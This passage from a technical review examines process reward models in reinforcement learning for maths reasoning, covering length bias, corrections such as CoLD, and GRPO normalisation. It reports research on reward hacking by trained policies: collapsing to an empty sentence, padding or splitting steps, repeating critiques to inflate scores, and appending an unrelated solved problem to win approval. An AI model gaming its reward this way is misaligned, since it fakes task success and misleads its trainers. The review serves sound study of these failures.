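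With c = 1.1 and r between 0 and 1, every corrected score is negative. This makes no difference when the scores are only used to rank solutions by their worst step. But summing them during training would reward shorter solutions, as summing logarithms does, whether or not the original PRM had a length bias.

One objection to joint training is that some of the correlation between score and length may reflect correctness. If longer steps are correct more often, a good PRM should score them higher on average, but the training objective penalises it for doing so.

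### What the correction changes

Zheng and colleagues tested CoLD mainly by best-of-16 selection. Each problem had 16 solutions, eight sampled from a language model and eight lengthened versions, and the PRM picked the one whose lowest step score was highest. The table compares a PRM they trained on PRM800K with the jointly trained CoLD version. GSM-Plus is a set of altered grade-school problems.

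| Solutions written by | Test | Accuracy, original PRM | Accuracy, CoLD | Tokens, original PRM | Tokens, CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | MATH500 | 44.8% | 49.2% | 556 | 313 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | GSM-Plus | 71.0% | 73.8% | 325 | 203 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH500 | 37.0% | 37.2% | 555 | 376 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GSM-Plus | 59.5% | 61.4% | 336 | 239 |
| MuggleMath-13B | MATH500 | 30.4% | 31.4% | 411 | 309 |
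| MuggleMath-13B | GSM-Plus | 59.1% | 60.3% | 288 | 243 |

The selected solutions are much shorter, but half of the candidates were copies that the experimenters had padded. Picking an original instead of its padded copy reduces the length and leaves the accuracy unchanged. Ordinary samples would contain less padding, so the reduction would probably be smaller. The accuracy gains are harder to attribute to the padding, since they require picking a different solution. They are modest except with Llama, which gained 4.4 points on MATH500, or 22 more problems solved out of 500. Accuracy also rose with two stronger models, from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

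Most of the accuracy gain came from the learned parts of the method, and most of the shortening came from the explicit penalty. With Llama on MATH500, joint training and the bias estimator without the penalty gave 48.2% accuracy and a length of 495 tokens. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to 49.2% and cut the length to 313 tokens. A much stronger penalty (α = 0.1) cut the length to 223 tokens, but accuracy fell to 38.8%, well below the original PRM's.

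Using only the penalty also gave 495 tokens. Zheng and colleagues list its accuracy as 44.8% in one table and 43.2% in another. Only the first figure is consistent with the 58.2% that both tables give as the average with GSM-Plus, where accuracy was 71.5%. So the mild penalty probably left accuracy unchanged, and the evidence that penalising length can remove useful reasoning comes from the stronger settings.

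The version that leaves the PRM unchanged also worked on PRMs from other groups. With Llama's solutions to MATH500, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's accuracy from 45.0% to 49.0% and cut the length of the selected solutions from 595 tokens to 331. Accuracy rose less for the Math-Shepherd PRM (46.4% to 47.2%) and EurusPRM, which uses implicit rewards (49.0% to 50.6%). But with MetaMath-Mistral-7B's solutions, EurusPRM's accuracy fell from 43.2% to 42.0%. Zheng and colleagues also tried corrections that other researchers had designed for reward models that score whole answers, and these did worse. Of the four they tried besides the plain penalty, three lowered accuracy and selected longer solutions than the uncorrected PRM did.

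Zheng and colleagues also used the corrected scores for reinforcement learning. They trained a small policy by GRPO, with rewards from ReasonFlux-PRM, a PRM designed for long reasoning. The policy wrote six answers per problem, each of up to 16,384 tokens. On MATH500, training with the corrected PRM led to higher accuracy and shorter answers than training with the uncorrected one, but the paper reports these results only in a plot, without exact values. The main text names the policy as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, but the appendix names it as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general model without the specialised maths training.

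This run doesn't show that length bias had been making the answers longer, because the full formula subtracts a penalty for every token and could shorten the answers even if ReasonFlux-PRM had no length bias. A run with ReasonFlux-PRM and a plain length penalty would help separate the two explanations, but Zheng and colleagues only compare CoLD with the uncorrected PRM. The rise in accuracy is more encouraging, since a length penalty alone wouldn't obviously produce it.

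### Evidence against a general preference

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran a similar padding test and got a different result. They had GPT-4o edit the solutions in ProcessBench, for example by expanding "Divide both sides by 4 to isolate x" into a long sentence beginning "Now, in order to solve for the variable x", and measured how the score of the whole solution changed. For Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, which estimates the chance of success, they used the last step's score. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error, they used the lowest step score. The table gives the average change, with the standard deviation in brackets.

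| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Less verbose | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Numbers in the problem changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |

A PRM biased toward longer text should score the lengthened solutions higher and the shortened ones lower. But lengthening, shortening and rephrasing all lowered the scores slightly. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o's rewriting itself lowered the scores, and that length had little or no effect. The last row shows that the scores can change a lot when the solution no longer fits the problem. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these PRMs are largely free of the length and style biases known from outcome reward models.

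A language model used as a judge can even rate long steps too harshly. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate 594,690 steps from PRM800K as sound or unsound and compared its ratings with the human labels. GPT-5-mini rated a smaller share of steps sound than the human labelers did, especially among long steps. The gap was 10 percentage points for steps under 50 characters, about 7 points for steps between 50 and 200 characters, and about 30 points for longer steps, so it didn't grow steadily with length.

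The study compared different steps rather than padded and unpadded versions of the same step. The long steps tended to come later in a solution, where the judge was also stricter. In the last fifth of a solution, the gap was 32 points for steps of all lengths. Murugaboopathy and colleagues list length as one possible reason for the strictness on late steps, and late position as one possible reason for the strictness on long steps, so the two effects are hard to separate. Human annotators may also have overlooked errors in long steps, which would make an accurate judge appear too strict on them.

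GPT-5-mini is also a general chat model following a grading prompt, not a PRM trained on step labels, so the result is most relevant to generative PRMs and to training runs that use a chat model as the judge. With such a judge, a policy could raise its score by splitting one 240-character step into two of 120 characters, which would add a step without adding text.

### Why the results differ

Differences between PRMs can't fully explain the different results, because both padding studies used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. In Tiwari and colleagues' test, lengthening lowered the score it gave by 0.01 on average. In Zheng and colleagues' best-of-16 test on MATH500, the solutions it picked from Llama's averaged 595 tokens, longer than those picked by the other three PRMs.

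That length is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Half of the candidates were padded, so a PRM unaffected by length would still pick a padded one about half the time. Suppose the originals averaged 330 tokens and the padded copies 660. The solutions picked by such a PRM would then average 495 tokens. In this example, a correction that favoured short text enough to always pick originals would cut the average by 165 tokens, even though there was no bias to remove. The average length of all the candidates would show how much of the real difference was due to bias, but the results tables don't include it.

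The two groups also used different language models to rewrite steps, and only Zheng and colleagues included exact duplicates. An edit that preserves meaning can still make a step easier to check by spelling out what the step relies on, in which case a higher score might be reasonable. Tiwari and colleagues discarded edits that failed an automatic check of meaning, and inspected by hand any pair whose score had changed by more than 0.5. This removed faulty edits, but large score changes got more scrutiny than small ones.

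The two papers also measured different things: Zheng and colleagues plot the scores of individual steps, while Tiwari and colleagues report one score per solution, the minimum across its steps. If padding raises four steps from 0.8 to 0.9 and leaves the worst step at 0.3, the solution's score stays at 0.3. A PRM could therefore give longer steps higher scores without changing the solution's score. This may explain why the plots differ from Tiwari and colleagues' averages, but it doesn't explain the best-of-16 results, which also used the minimum.

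An average over all steps can also hide a large effect on rare steps. In the GPT-5-mini data, only about 3% of steps are longer than 200 characters, so their 30-point gap adds less than one point to the average.

The spread of the score changes also matters when a procedure selects the highest-scoring solution. For both PRMs in Tiwari and colleagues' test, the average change from lengthening is half a standard deviation below zero. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about 31% of the lengthened solutions score higher than the originals. Suppose eight originals have the same score and each has one lengthened copy whose score changes independently. The chance that at least one copy beats all the originals is 1 − 0.69⁸, or about 95%, so the procedure would usually pick a lengthened copy even though lengthening lowers the average score. The same is true of shortened copies, because their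 changes have a similar average and spread. Selection would consistently favour length only if the lengthened copies were more likely than the shortened ones to get large increases.

The training labels may be one source of a real bias toward longer steps. Murugaboopathy and colleagues fitted a model that predicts whether a PRM800K step is labelled sound from its length, type and position. The coefficient on the logarithm of length was 0.46, so the odds of a "sound" label are about 1.4 times as high for a step twice as long with the same type and position. A PRM trained on these labels could learn to favour longer steps even when the extra length is padding. The corresponding coefficient for GPT-5-mini's ratings was only 0.03. The effect appears only after adjusting for type and position, since the raw share of sound steps stays between 90% and 92% across the common lengths.

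### Scoring attention instead of text

Another approach is to score the policy's internal activity as it writes. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model whose inputs are the policy's hidden states (the numbers that represent each token inside the network) and its attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The reward model has only about 46 million parameters. It is called an Attention Process Reward Model, but it gives the whole answer one score instead of scoring each step.

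Han and colleagues trained their reward model to score correct answers above wrong answers to the same question, and real attention maps above randomly altered ones. They checked its scores on 1,200 answers from each of two small Qwen models. Among correct answers, the correlation between score and length was close to zero (−0.08 for one model and −0.03 for the other). Among wrong answers it was negative, so longer ones tended to score lower. They describe this as decoupling the reward from length.

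A correlation near zero is weaker evidence than a padding test, because harder problems need longer answers and may also get lower scores, which could hide a preference for padding. The negative correlation among wrong answers may itself come from the reward model having learned to use length. In the runs without this reward model, wrong answers were typically longer than correct ones (a median of 706 tokens against 565 for the smaller model trained with GRPO), so a model trained to distinguish them could learn to give long answers lower scores.

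Han and colleagues also added the attention score to several reinforcement-learning methods, alongside a reward for correct final answers. Accuracy generally rose slightly, but the effect on length was inconsistent. Compared with the same method without the score, the typical answer became 17% shorter in one of the five comparisons and 22% longer in another (the smaller model trained with GRPO), and the average change was about −1%. Answers can therefore become longer even when the added reward has a near-zero or negative correlation with length, since other factors also affect length.

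### How a small bias can matter in training

Reinforcement learning can amplify a bias even if it is only 0.01 in a padding test. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so a tiny difference in reward can produce a large advantage when the scores in a group barely vary. Suppose the policy writes four correct answers to one problem, two concise ones with an average step score of 0.90 and two padded ones with 0.91. The mean is 0.905 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the concise answers get an advantage of −1 and the padded ones +1. The advantages would be the same if the padded answers had scored 1 and the concise ones 0.

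Adding a reward for the correct final answer doesn't help in this group, since all four answers receive it. In a group with both right and wrong answers, that reward would far outweigh a difference of 0.01. The bias therefore matters most on problems that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong, which are also the problems where only step scores provide a training signal.

Real step scores vary for many reasons besides length. If their standard deviation were 0.1, a bias of 0.01 would change the advantage by only about 0.1. But errors unrelated to length tend to cancel out over thousands of answers, whereas a bias shifts the advantage in the same direction each time.

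The KL penalty limits how far this can go, and its strength makes an enormous difference. If training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

(probability of y under the reference model) × exp(reward of y / β)

If two answers differ only in padding and the padded one scores 0.01 higher, the best policy at β = 0.04, the value in *Math-Shepherd*, multiplies the odds of the padded answer by exp(0.25), or about 1.3. At β = 0.001, the value in Zheng and colleagues' training run, it multiplies them by exp(10), or about 22,000. Actual training stops long before this optimum, but whether a bias is negligible still depends on β as well as on the PRM.

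The padding tests expanded ordinary solutions once, and usually only a little, but a policy can pad much more heavily during training. If each added sentence raises the reward by 0.01, ten may raise it by 0.1.

Tiwari and colleagues found a similar effect for style, though not specifically for length. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, but rephrasing the answers of a policy trained on Skywork scores lowered their scores by 0.17, from 0.64 to 0.47. The first test used the 7-billion-parameter version of the PRM and the second used the 1.5-billion-parameter version, so the PRM's size may explain some of the difference.

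## What does a policy learn when it is trained mainly on step scores?

A policy trained mainly on step scores may become more accurate for a while, but it usually ends up producing text that the PRM overrates. That text can be longer than a normal solution, shorter, or about as long, depending on the PRM, the rule for combining step scores and the format requirements. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give a general reason why policies learn to produce overrated text. A reward model gives the same score to many different texts, good and bad, and training moves the policy towards the ones that are easiest to produce.

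### One policy, two reward models

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, using PRM scores as the only reward. As in their padding tests, one run used the last step's score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, and another used the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0% as the policy collapsed to a single output, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

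The difference probably comes from what the two PRMs measure. Qwen's checks for errors, and this sentence contains none. Skywork's estimates the chance of success, which should be low for a bare announcement, so the policy had to write something that resembled a solution, even if it was unsound. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted unfounded assumptions into existing solutions, scores from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM fell by only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for Qwen's. But the two PRMs in the training runs also differ in size and combining rule, and no run isolated any of these differences.

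Token strings chosen to raise scores could also push the smaller Skywork PRM's scores for flawed solutions above 0.9. They had little effect on the larger Skywork PRM and didn't raise the Qwen PRM's scores. But the Qwen PRM still failed within 100 steps as a training reward, so resistance to this kind of attack is weak evidence that a PRM will work in training.

### How much of the reward was style?

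As mentioned earlier, rephrasing the Skywork-trained policy's answers lowered their average score, from 0.641 to 0.472. Tiwari and colleagues ran this test on the 2025 AIME problems and left the mathematics unchanged, so the answers should have kept their scores if the policy had simply learned to reason better. The untrained policy's answers averaged 0.246, which gives

total gain: 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

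loss from rephrasing: 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

share of the gain lost: 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the other 57% to content.

The calculation assumes that rephrasing does not lower an ordinary answer's score. In their earlier test with the larger Skywork PRM, it lowered the score by 0.02, and subtracting that would reduce the share from 43% to about 38%. But 43% may also be too low, because GPT-4o, which did the rephrasing, writes fluently and may have replaced one style that the PRM overrates with another.

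The 57% is harder to interpret because "content" here means anything that survives rephrasing, which could be better reasoning or wrong reasoning that looks more complete. The reward was the score of the last step, which should depend only on whether the answer is right, since the solution is finished by then. An accurate PRM would have scored the untrained policy close to 0, not 0.246, because that policy could solve almost none of these problems. If the trained policy did as badly on the 2025 problems as on the 2024 ones, almost none of the 0.395 reflected correct answers, regardless of whether style or something else produced it.

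### Were the problems too hard?

The low accuracy in these runs is weak evidence that PRMs make bad rewards, because the policy had almost no chance of solving the problems from the start. A verifiable reward would also have worked poorly, since GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, but the experiment didn't include such a run for comparison. The runs show that a policy can raise its PRM reward almost to the maximum without becoming more accurate, but not what happens on problems it can sometimes solve.

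Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, tested easier problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH using PRM scores without known answers. The model started at about 53% accuracy on their validation problems. Accuracy fell to 2.2% with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of ReasonFlux-PRM and to 0.0% with the 7-billion-parameter version. With PURE's PRM, it rose from 53.1% to 55.2% at step 20, then reached 0.0% at around step 40. The problems were learnable, since training the same model with known answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 46.9% to 68.3%.

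So having solvable problems doesn't prevent a collapse. A policy that still attempted the problems, even badly, would get a few right, so one with an accuracy of exactly 0.0% had probably stopped giving answers that the checker could read. This can happen without the policy getting worse at mathematics. In Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, policies trained with a lenient answer checker gradually stopped putting their final answers in the box that marks them. A strict checker removed this drift without lowering accuracy. But Ye and colleagues plot only accuracy for the PRM runs, so we can't tell whether the answers were unmarked or empty.

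PURE's developers had much better results with the same PRM. Training on its scores alone raised accuracy and stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The two studies used different policies and many different training settings, so it is hard to say why the PRM failed by step 40 in one and lasted past step 200 in the other. Together, they suggest that step scores can teach a policy something on problems within its reach, but that the useful period may be very short and its length is hard to predict.

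*PRPO* (2026) instead proposes that these collapses happen because step scores fluctuate so much within an answer that they produce conflicting advantages. The collapse would then be a failure of optimisation rather than an exploit. This doesn't fit the run with Qwen's PRM, where the reward rose to its maximum and stayed there, which shows that the optimiser was working well but on the wrong target. Conflicting advantages could still contribute to collapses in which the reward becomes erratic.

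### Exploits that make answers longer

Averaged step scores can reward padding in real training runs as well as in Gao and colleagues' artificial answers. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a generative PRM that judges each step and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. In one version, the reward for an answer in a valid format was

0.4 × (steps judged correct / all steps) + 0.6 × (1 if the final verdict is yes, otherwise 0)

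As training went on, the reward and the average number of steps per answer rose together. Rahman and colleagues show two correct answers to a problem about number bases. The policy used 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270, when it gave separate steps to remarks such as "The notation 17_b represents a number in base b." This reward nevertheless led to the lowest test accuracy of the four rewards they tried with this PRM.

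Splitting a solution into more steps can raise the reward because a step the PRM marks wrong becomes a smaller fraction of the total. If the PRM marks one step out of 19 wrong, the fraction judged correct is 0.947. If it marks one out of 39 wrong, the fraction is 0.974, which raises the reward by only 0.011. This small increase can still affect training when every answer in a group gets the same final verdict, because GRPO then magnifies it, as it does a small length bias. Splitting gains nothing when the PRM marks every step correct, so the incentive is strongest where the policy makes mistakes or the PRM marks correct steps wrong.

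The number of steps grew even more under Selective Advantage, a reward scheme that Rahman and colleagues designed to make better use of the step verdicts. It reinforces a step in an above-average answer only if the PRM marks it correct, and discourages a step in a below-average answer only if the PRM marks it wrong. All other steps get an advantage of zero. Without a penalty on the number of steps, answers kept gaining steps throughout training. Rahman and colleagues observed that the PRM performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong, and they argue that this cancelled the selection. The formula also suggests an incentive to write more steps than the PRM can check, because when few steps are marked wrong, nearly all of them are reinforced if the answer succeeds and hardly any are discouraged if it fails.

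Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found a related exploit outside mathematics. Their policy was itself a generative reward model that read two responses to a request, critiqued them and chose the better one. It earned an outcome reward for choosing correctly and a process reward when its main criticisms matched a human reviewer's. Late in long training runs, it began repeating the same critiques. Its outputs became excessively long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The paper gives no figures for these changes.

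The policy earned the reward when its agreement with the human, measured by an F1 score, was above 0.5. F1 combines precision (the share of the policy's criticisms that the human also made) and recall (the share of the human's criticisms that the policy found). Repeating a matching criticism can raise F1 if the comparison counts each copy separately. Suppose the human made two criticisms and the policy makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33, so the policy gets no reward. If it writes the matching criticism four times, it has seven criticisms, of which four match. Precision rises to 4/7 and F1 to 0.53, so the policy earns the reward without finding anything new. This is probably what happened, since the team responded by telling GPT-5-mini, which made the comparison, to check for repeated arguments first.

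An earlier version of the reward used only recall, which never falls when the policy adds another criticism, so the policy learned to write far too many critiques. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. Switching to F1 removed the reward for indiscriminate criticism, but the policy then learned to pad in a different way.

Answers can grow longer even when there is no obvious unit, such as a step, that the policy can repeat to earn more reward. In *PAPO* (2026), the process reward was a single quality score for the whole answer, yet answers became much longer well before accuracy collapsed.

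### Exploits that make answers shorter

The empty sentence that Qwen's PRM rewarded is the same exploit as PURE's "Thank you.", and both runs used the minimum step score.

A policy can also use fewer steps while still attempting the problem. Rahman and colleagues tested Global Step-Reward, in which each step of a K-step answer earns +1/K if correct and −1/K if wrong. The policy learned to put its entire solution inside a single pair of step tags. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns the full reward of 1, whereas each correct step in an answer split into several steps earns only a fraction of it.

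Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because ten correct steps at 0.1 each also add up to 1. The rest comes from the baseline. The scheme pools the steps of every answer in the group, subtracts their average reward from each step, divides by their standard deviation, and credits each step with the total from that point on. Take a group of two fully correct answers, one with a single step and one with ten. The 11 step rewards average 2/11, or 0.18. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages at the first step are

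one-step answer: 1 − 0.18 = +0.82

ten-step answer: 10 × (0.1 − 0.18) = −0.82

Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.26 turns these into about +3.2 and −3.2. This part of the advantage has a weight of only 0.2, but when all the final verdicts in a group agree, nothing else counteracts it. PURE's original baseline led to one-step answers for the same reason. Since two research groups using different PRMs had the same arithmetic problem, it is unlikely that either PRM was the cause.

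However, a fall in the number of steps doesn't always indicate an exploit. *ExpRL* (2026) used headings as step boundaries, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct normally wrote several per answer. After training with process rewards, many answers had one heading or none. *ExpRL* attributes this to a limit on answer length, because the headings did not disappear in the same way in a run without the limit. That run also used a different version of the model, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the limit, but it shows that process rewards don't always cause a model to merge steps.

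Answers can also shrink with no process reward at all. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three training runs on questions about sound recordings. With ordinary GRPO, the average answer length fell almost to zero as the policy learned to answer without reasoning. With an added process reward that scored the reasoning against a list of criteria, answers grew without limit. The full method also included a length penalty, which kept answer length steady. Here answers grew when the process reward was added and shrank under the outcome reward alone, the reverse of what happened with Qwen's PRM on the AIME problems.

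### Exploits that change what is judged

Some exploits affect length only incidentally, or not at all. In the most striking example from *ScalePRM*, the reward was just the PRM's final verdict, with no format rules. The policy attempted the given problem, then added a different problem that it could solve, along with the solution. The PRM approved the response based on the added problem.

One problem asked how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The policy correctly worked out the walker's original speed, 2.5 kilometres per hour, but gave that as its answer instead of 204 minutes. It then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, repeated the calculation, and received a reward of 1.0. With two versions of the PRM, one that writes critiques and one that gives only verdicts, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500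 and AIME fell almost to zero. A reward model that judged only the final answer worked until about training step 400, then failed suddenly. The exploit therefore doesn't depend on step scores, although it appeared much sooner with the two PRMs.

The added problem makes the answer longer, but the policy earns the reward by replacing the question, not by writing more. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by rewarding an answer only if it had exactly one answer tag and one boxed result, with nothing after them. These rules block one way of exploiting the PRM's weakness but don't fix the weakness itself.

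Other PRMs may share this weakness. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the question from the input, Qwen's PRM lowered its scores by only 0.07 on average, and the larger Skywork PRM by 0.20. Their results are less clear for solutions paired with an unrelated question. They describe Skywork's PRM as reliably catching the mismatch and Qwen's as largely missing it, but Qwen's scores fell more on average, by 0.32 compared with 0.20 for Skywork's. Both drops are small for solutions to the wrong problem.

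In all these experiments, nobody knows the true quality of each step in the policy's answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the quality exactly. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by citing the features that mattered, such as the tool involved or the user's role. The ten features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the program can check every case. The true reward is an F1 score for the cited features, with deductions for excessive length or stating the wrong decision.

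They then trained language models with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps each on deliberately flawed versions of this reward, while recording the true reward, which was 0.731 before training. The sufficiency reward checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, and the recall reward checks whether the policy found the features that mattered. Neither penalizes citing irrelevant features.

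| Reward used in training | Its final value | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Sufficiency | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

With the sufficiency reward, the policy learned to cite nearly every feature, averaging 7.5 in one run and 8.6 in another. In one late answer, it cited eight features when three decided the case. If only those three mattered, the answer would have a precision of 3/8 and an F1 score of 0.55 but still earn a perfect sufficiency reward. With the exact reward, the average number of cited features fell from 5.3 to 3.9 in one run.

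In the sufficiency runs, the policy did this without writing noticeably more, since citing another feature takes only a few words. The exploit would not have shown up in a chart of answer length, but it was visible in a count of cited features within the first third of training.

The last row of the table shows a limit of outcome rewards. Every answer soon stated the right decision, so all the rewards in a group were equal, and 137 of the 150 training steps produced no learning signal. The explanations did not improve, but the outcome reward also gave the policy no incentive to pad them.

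These rewards were hand-written programs, not learned PRMs, so the experiment can't show how often real PRMs have the same flaw. But it gives unusually direct evidence that a reward unaffected by irrelevant additions makes a policy worse, rather than just failing to improve it. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency comparison in ten further runs, varying the model, software and other settings. The true reward ended lower than in the exact-reward run all ten times, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them, but the size of the loss varied too much to predict.

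## How much of a change in answer length comes from the reward model?

Most published experiments can't isolate the reward model's effect on answer length, because the training algorithm, the choice of problems and the token limit also affect length, sometimes more than a learned reward does. In one experiment, changing the loss function while keeping the reward the same made answers about 50% longer. Han and colleagues' comparisons with and without their attention score come closer to isolating a learned reward's effect, but answers got longer in some comparisons and shorter in others.

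### Growth under outcome rewards

Training on final answers alone can make answers much longer, and some of this growth is useful. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with rewards for a correct final answer and for the required format. Its answers averaged about 500 tokens at first and grew steadily, while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.08% to 37.08%. The model also used more words for checking ("verify"), reflection ("wait") and correction ("revise"). In one example, the untrained model started on a cubic equation and stopped without an answer, while the trained model solved it and then checked whether a smaller value could also work.

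Such words are only weak evidence of useful checking. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found these words in base models before any reinforcement learning. They also found that in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without example solutions, answers with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

A policy can also become more accurate without writing longer answers. Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long solutions by imitating R1. Its AIME accuracy rose from 28.67% to 39.33% while its answers became slightly shorter, perhaps because training removed redundant steps that the model had copied from R1.

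### Dividing by answer length

Because the common version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, each token in an answer with advantage A and L tokens gets a weight of A / L:

| Answer | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right (A = +1) | +0.01 per token | +0.001 per token |
| Wrong (A = −1) | −0.01 per token | −0.001 per token |

Without the division, every token would get a weight of A, so dividing by L has the same effect as replacing the answer's advantage with A / L. A 1,000-token wrong answer is then penalised only a tenth as much per token as a 100-token one. The update therefore favours short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones. Correctness is determined only after an answer is written, but the policy can still learn to write more on the kinds of problem it usually gets wrong.

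Liu and colleagues identified this bias and noted that it also applies to process rewards, where a below-average score has the same effect as a wrong answer. They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it, so switching from GRPO to PPO may not remove the bias.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of the answer's own length. PURE uses the same constant. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. They compared Dr. GRPO with ordinary GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with a verifiable reward. Answers grew under both methods while the reward was rising, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had slowed down. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar. The paper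 shows these results only in charts and tests both changes together, so it gives no figure for the effect of changing the length division alone.

The size of the bias seems to depend on the starting model. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) found that with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, dividing by each answer's length made training unstable and left wrong answers much longer than right ones. Training was stable with a model that had learned from R1's solutions. The base model's answers to the same problem varied far more in length (a standard deviation of 1.10 times the mean, compared with 0.45), so the division weighted them more unequally. In a small check on 100 grade-school problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left right ones at 212. This is consistent with the bias, but the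 difference is too small to say much.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the bias is usually minor in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly balance. They think it is worse in GSPO, a variant that limits probability changes for whole answers instead of single tokens. This limit excludes more wrong answers than right ones from the update, so the preference for short right answers dominates. When they changed only the loss function, a vision-language model's answers got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

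Their correction multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. With the same reward, Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 3,940 tokens instead of GSPO's 2,611, and those of a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 11,014 instead of 6,757. The smaller model's average accuracy was also higher, at 41.3% compared with 37.3%, so the extra length was probably not all padding. However, dividing by length helps to keep training stable, because the noise in an answer's contribution grows with its length (*VL Norm*, 2025).

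### Problems, batches and token limits

The choice of training problems can determine whether answers get longer or shorter. Under GSPO, the vision-language model's answers got shorter with one training dataset but longer when Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) argues that the common practice of discarding easy problems lengthens answers, because the problems that remain need longer solutions.

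Batch settings can also reverse the direction in which answer length changes. When Nohara and colleagues sampled answers to 512 problems and then updated the policy on 32 at a time, answers became shorter and test scores fell. Most of these updates used answers from a slightly outdated version of the policy. When they sampled answers to 64 problems and updated on all 64 together, answers became longer and scores stayed stable.

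A token limit acts as a length penalty, since an answer that is cut off before its final line gets no reward. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, further trained a small model using ordinary GRPO with a 4,000-token limit and no length reward or PRM. The model's earlier training had allowed up to 24,000 tokens. Average length on five mathematics tests fell by 26%, from 5,118 to 3,775 tokens, while accuracy changed little (52.4% to 53.6%). When they cut the original model's answers off at 4,000 tokens, about 29% of the correct ones no longer passed the answer check.

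Some PRM experiments also include an explicit length penalty. *PRPO* penalises answers beyond 1,024 tokens in every method it compares except PURE, so its results can't show whether PURE's treatment of step scores makes answers longer. A length penalty also makes it unclear why CoLD's policy gives shorter answers.

### Paying for length directly

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the reward explicitly favours length. They used

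reward = (answer length / maximum length) + (1 if correct, otherwise −1)

A wrong answer that reaches the length limit gets 0, while a very short wrong answer gets almost −1. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the advantages depend only on length. Answers grew quickly, fewer finished within the limit, and accuracy suffered. When Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, 52.9% of answers were hitting the limit by training step 54.

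A PRM with a length bias creates a weaker form of the same incentive. If accuracy falls in a PRM run as answers grow, the policy may be running out of tokens, so it helps to report the share of unfinished answers alongside accuracy. When Chen and colleagues rewarded words such as "wait" and "verify", counting at most 20 per answer, answers still grew, but without the same loss of accuracy.

### Accuracy gains without correct answers

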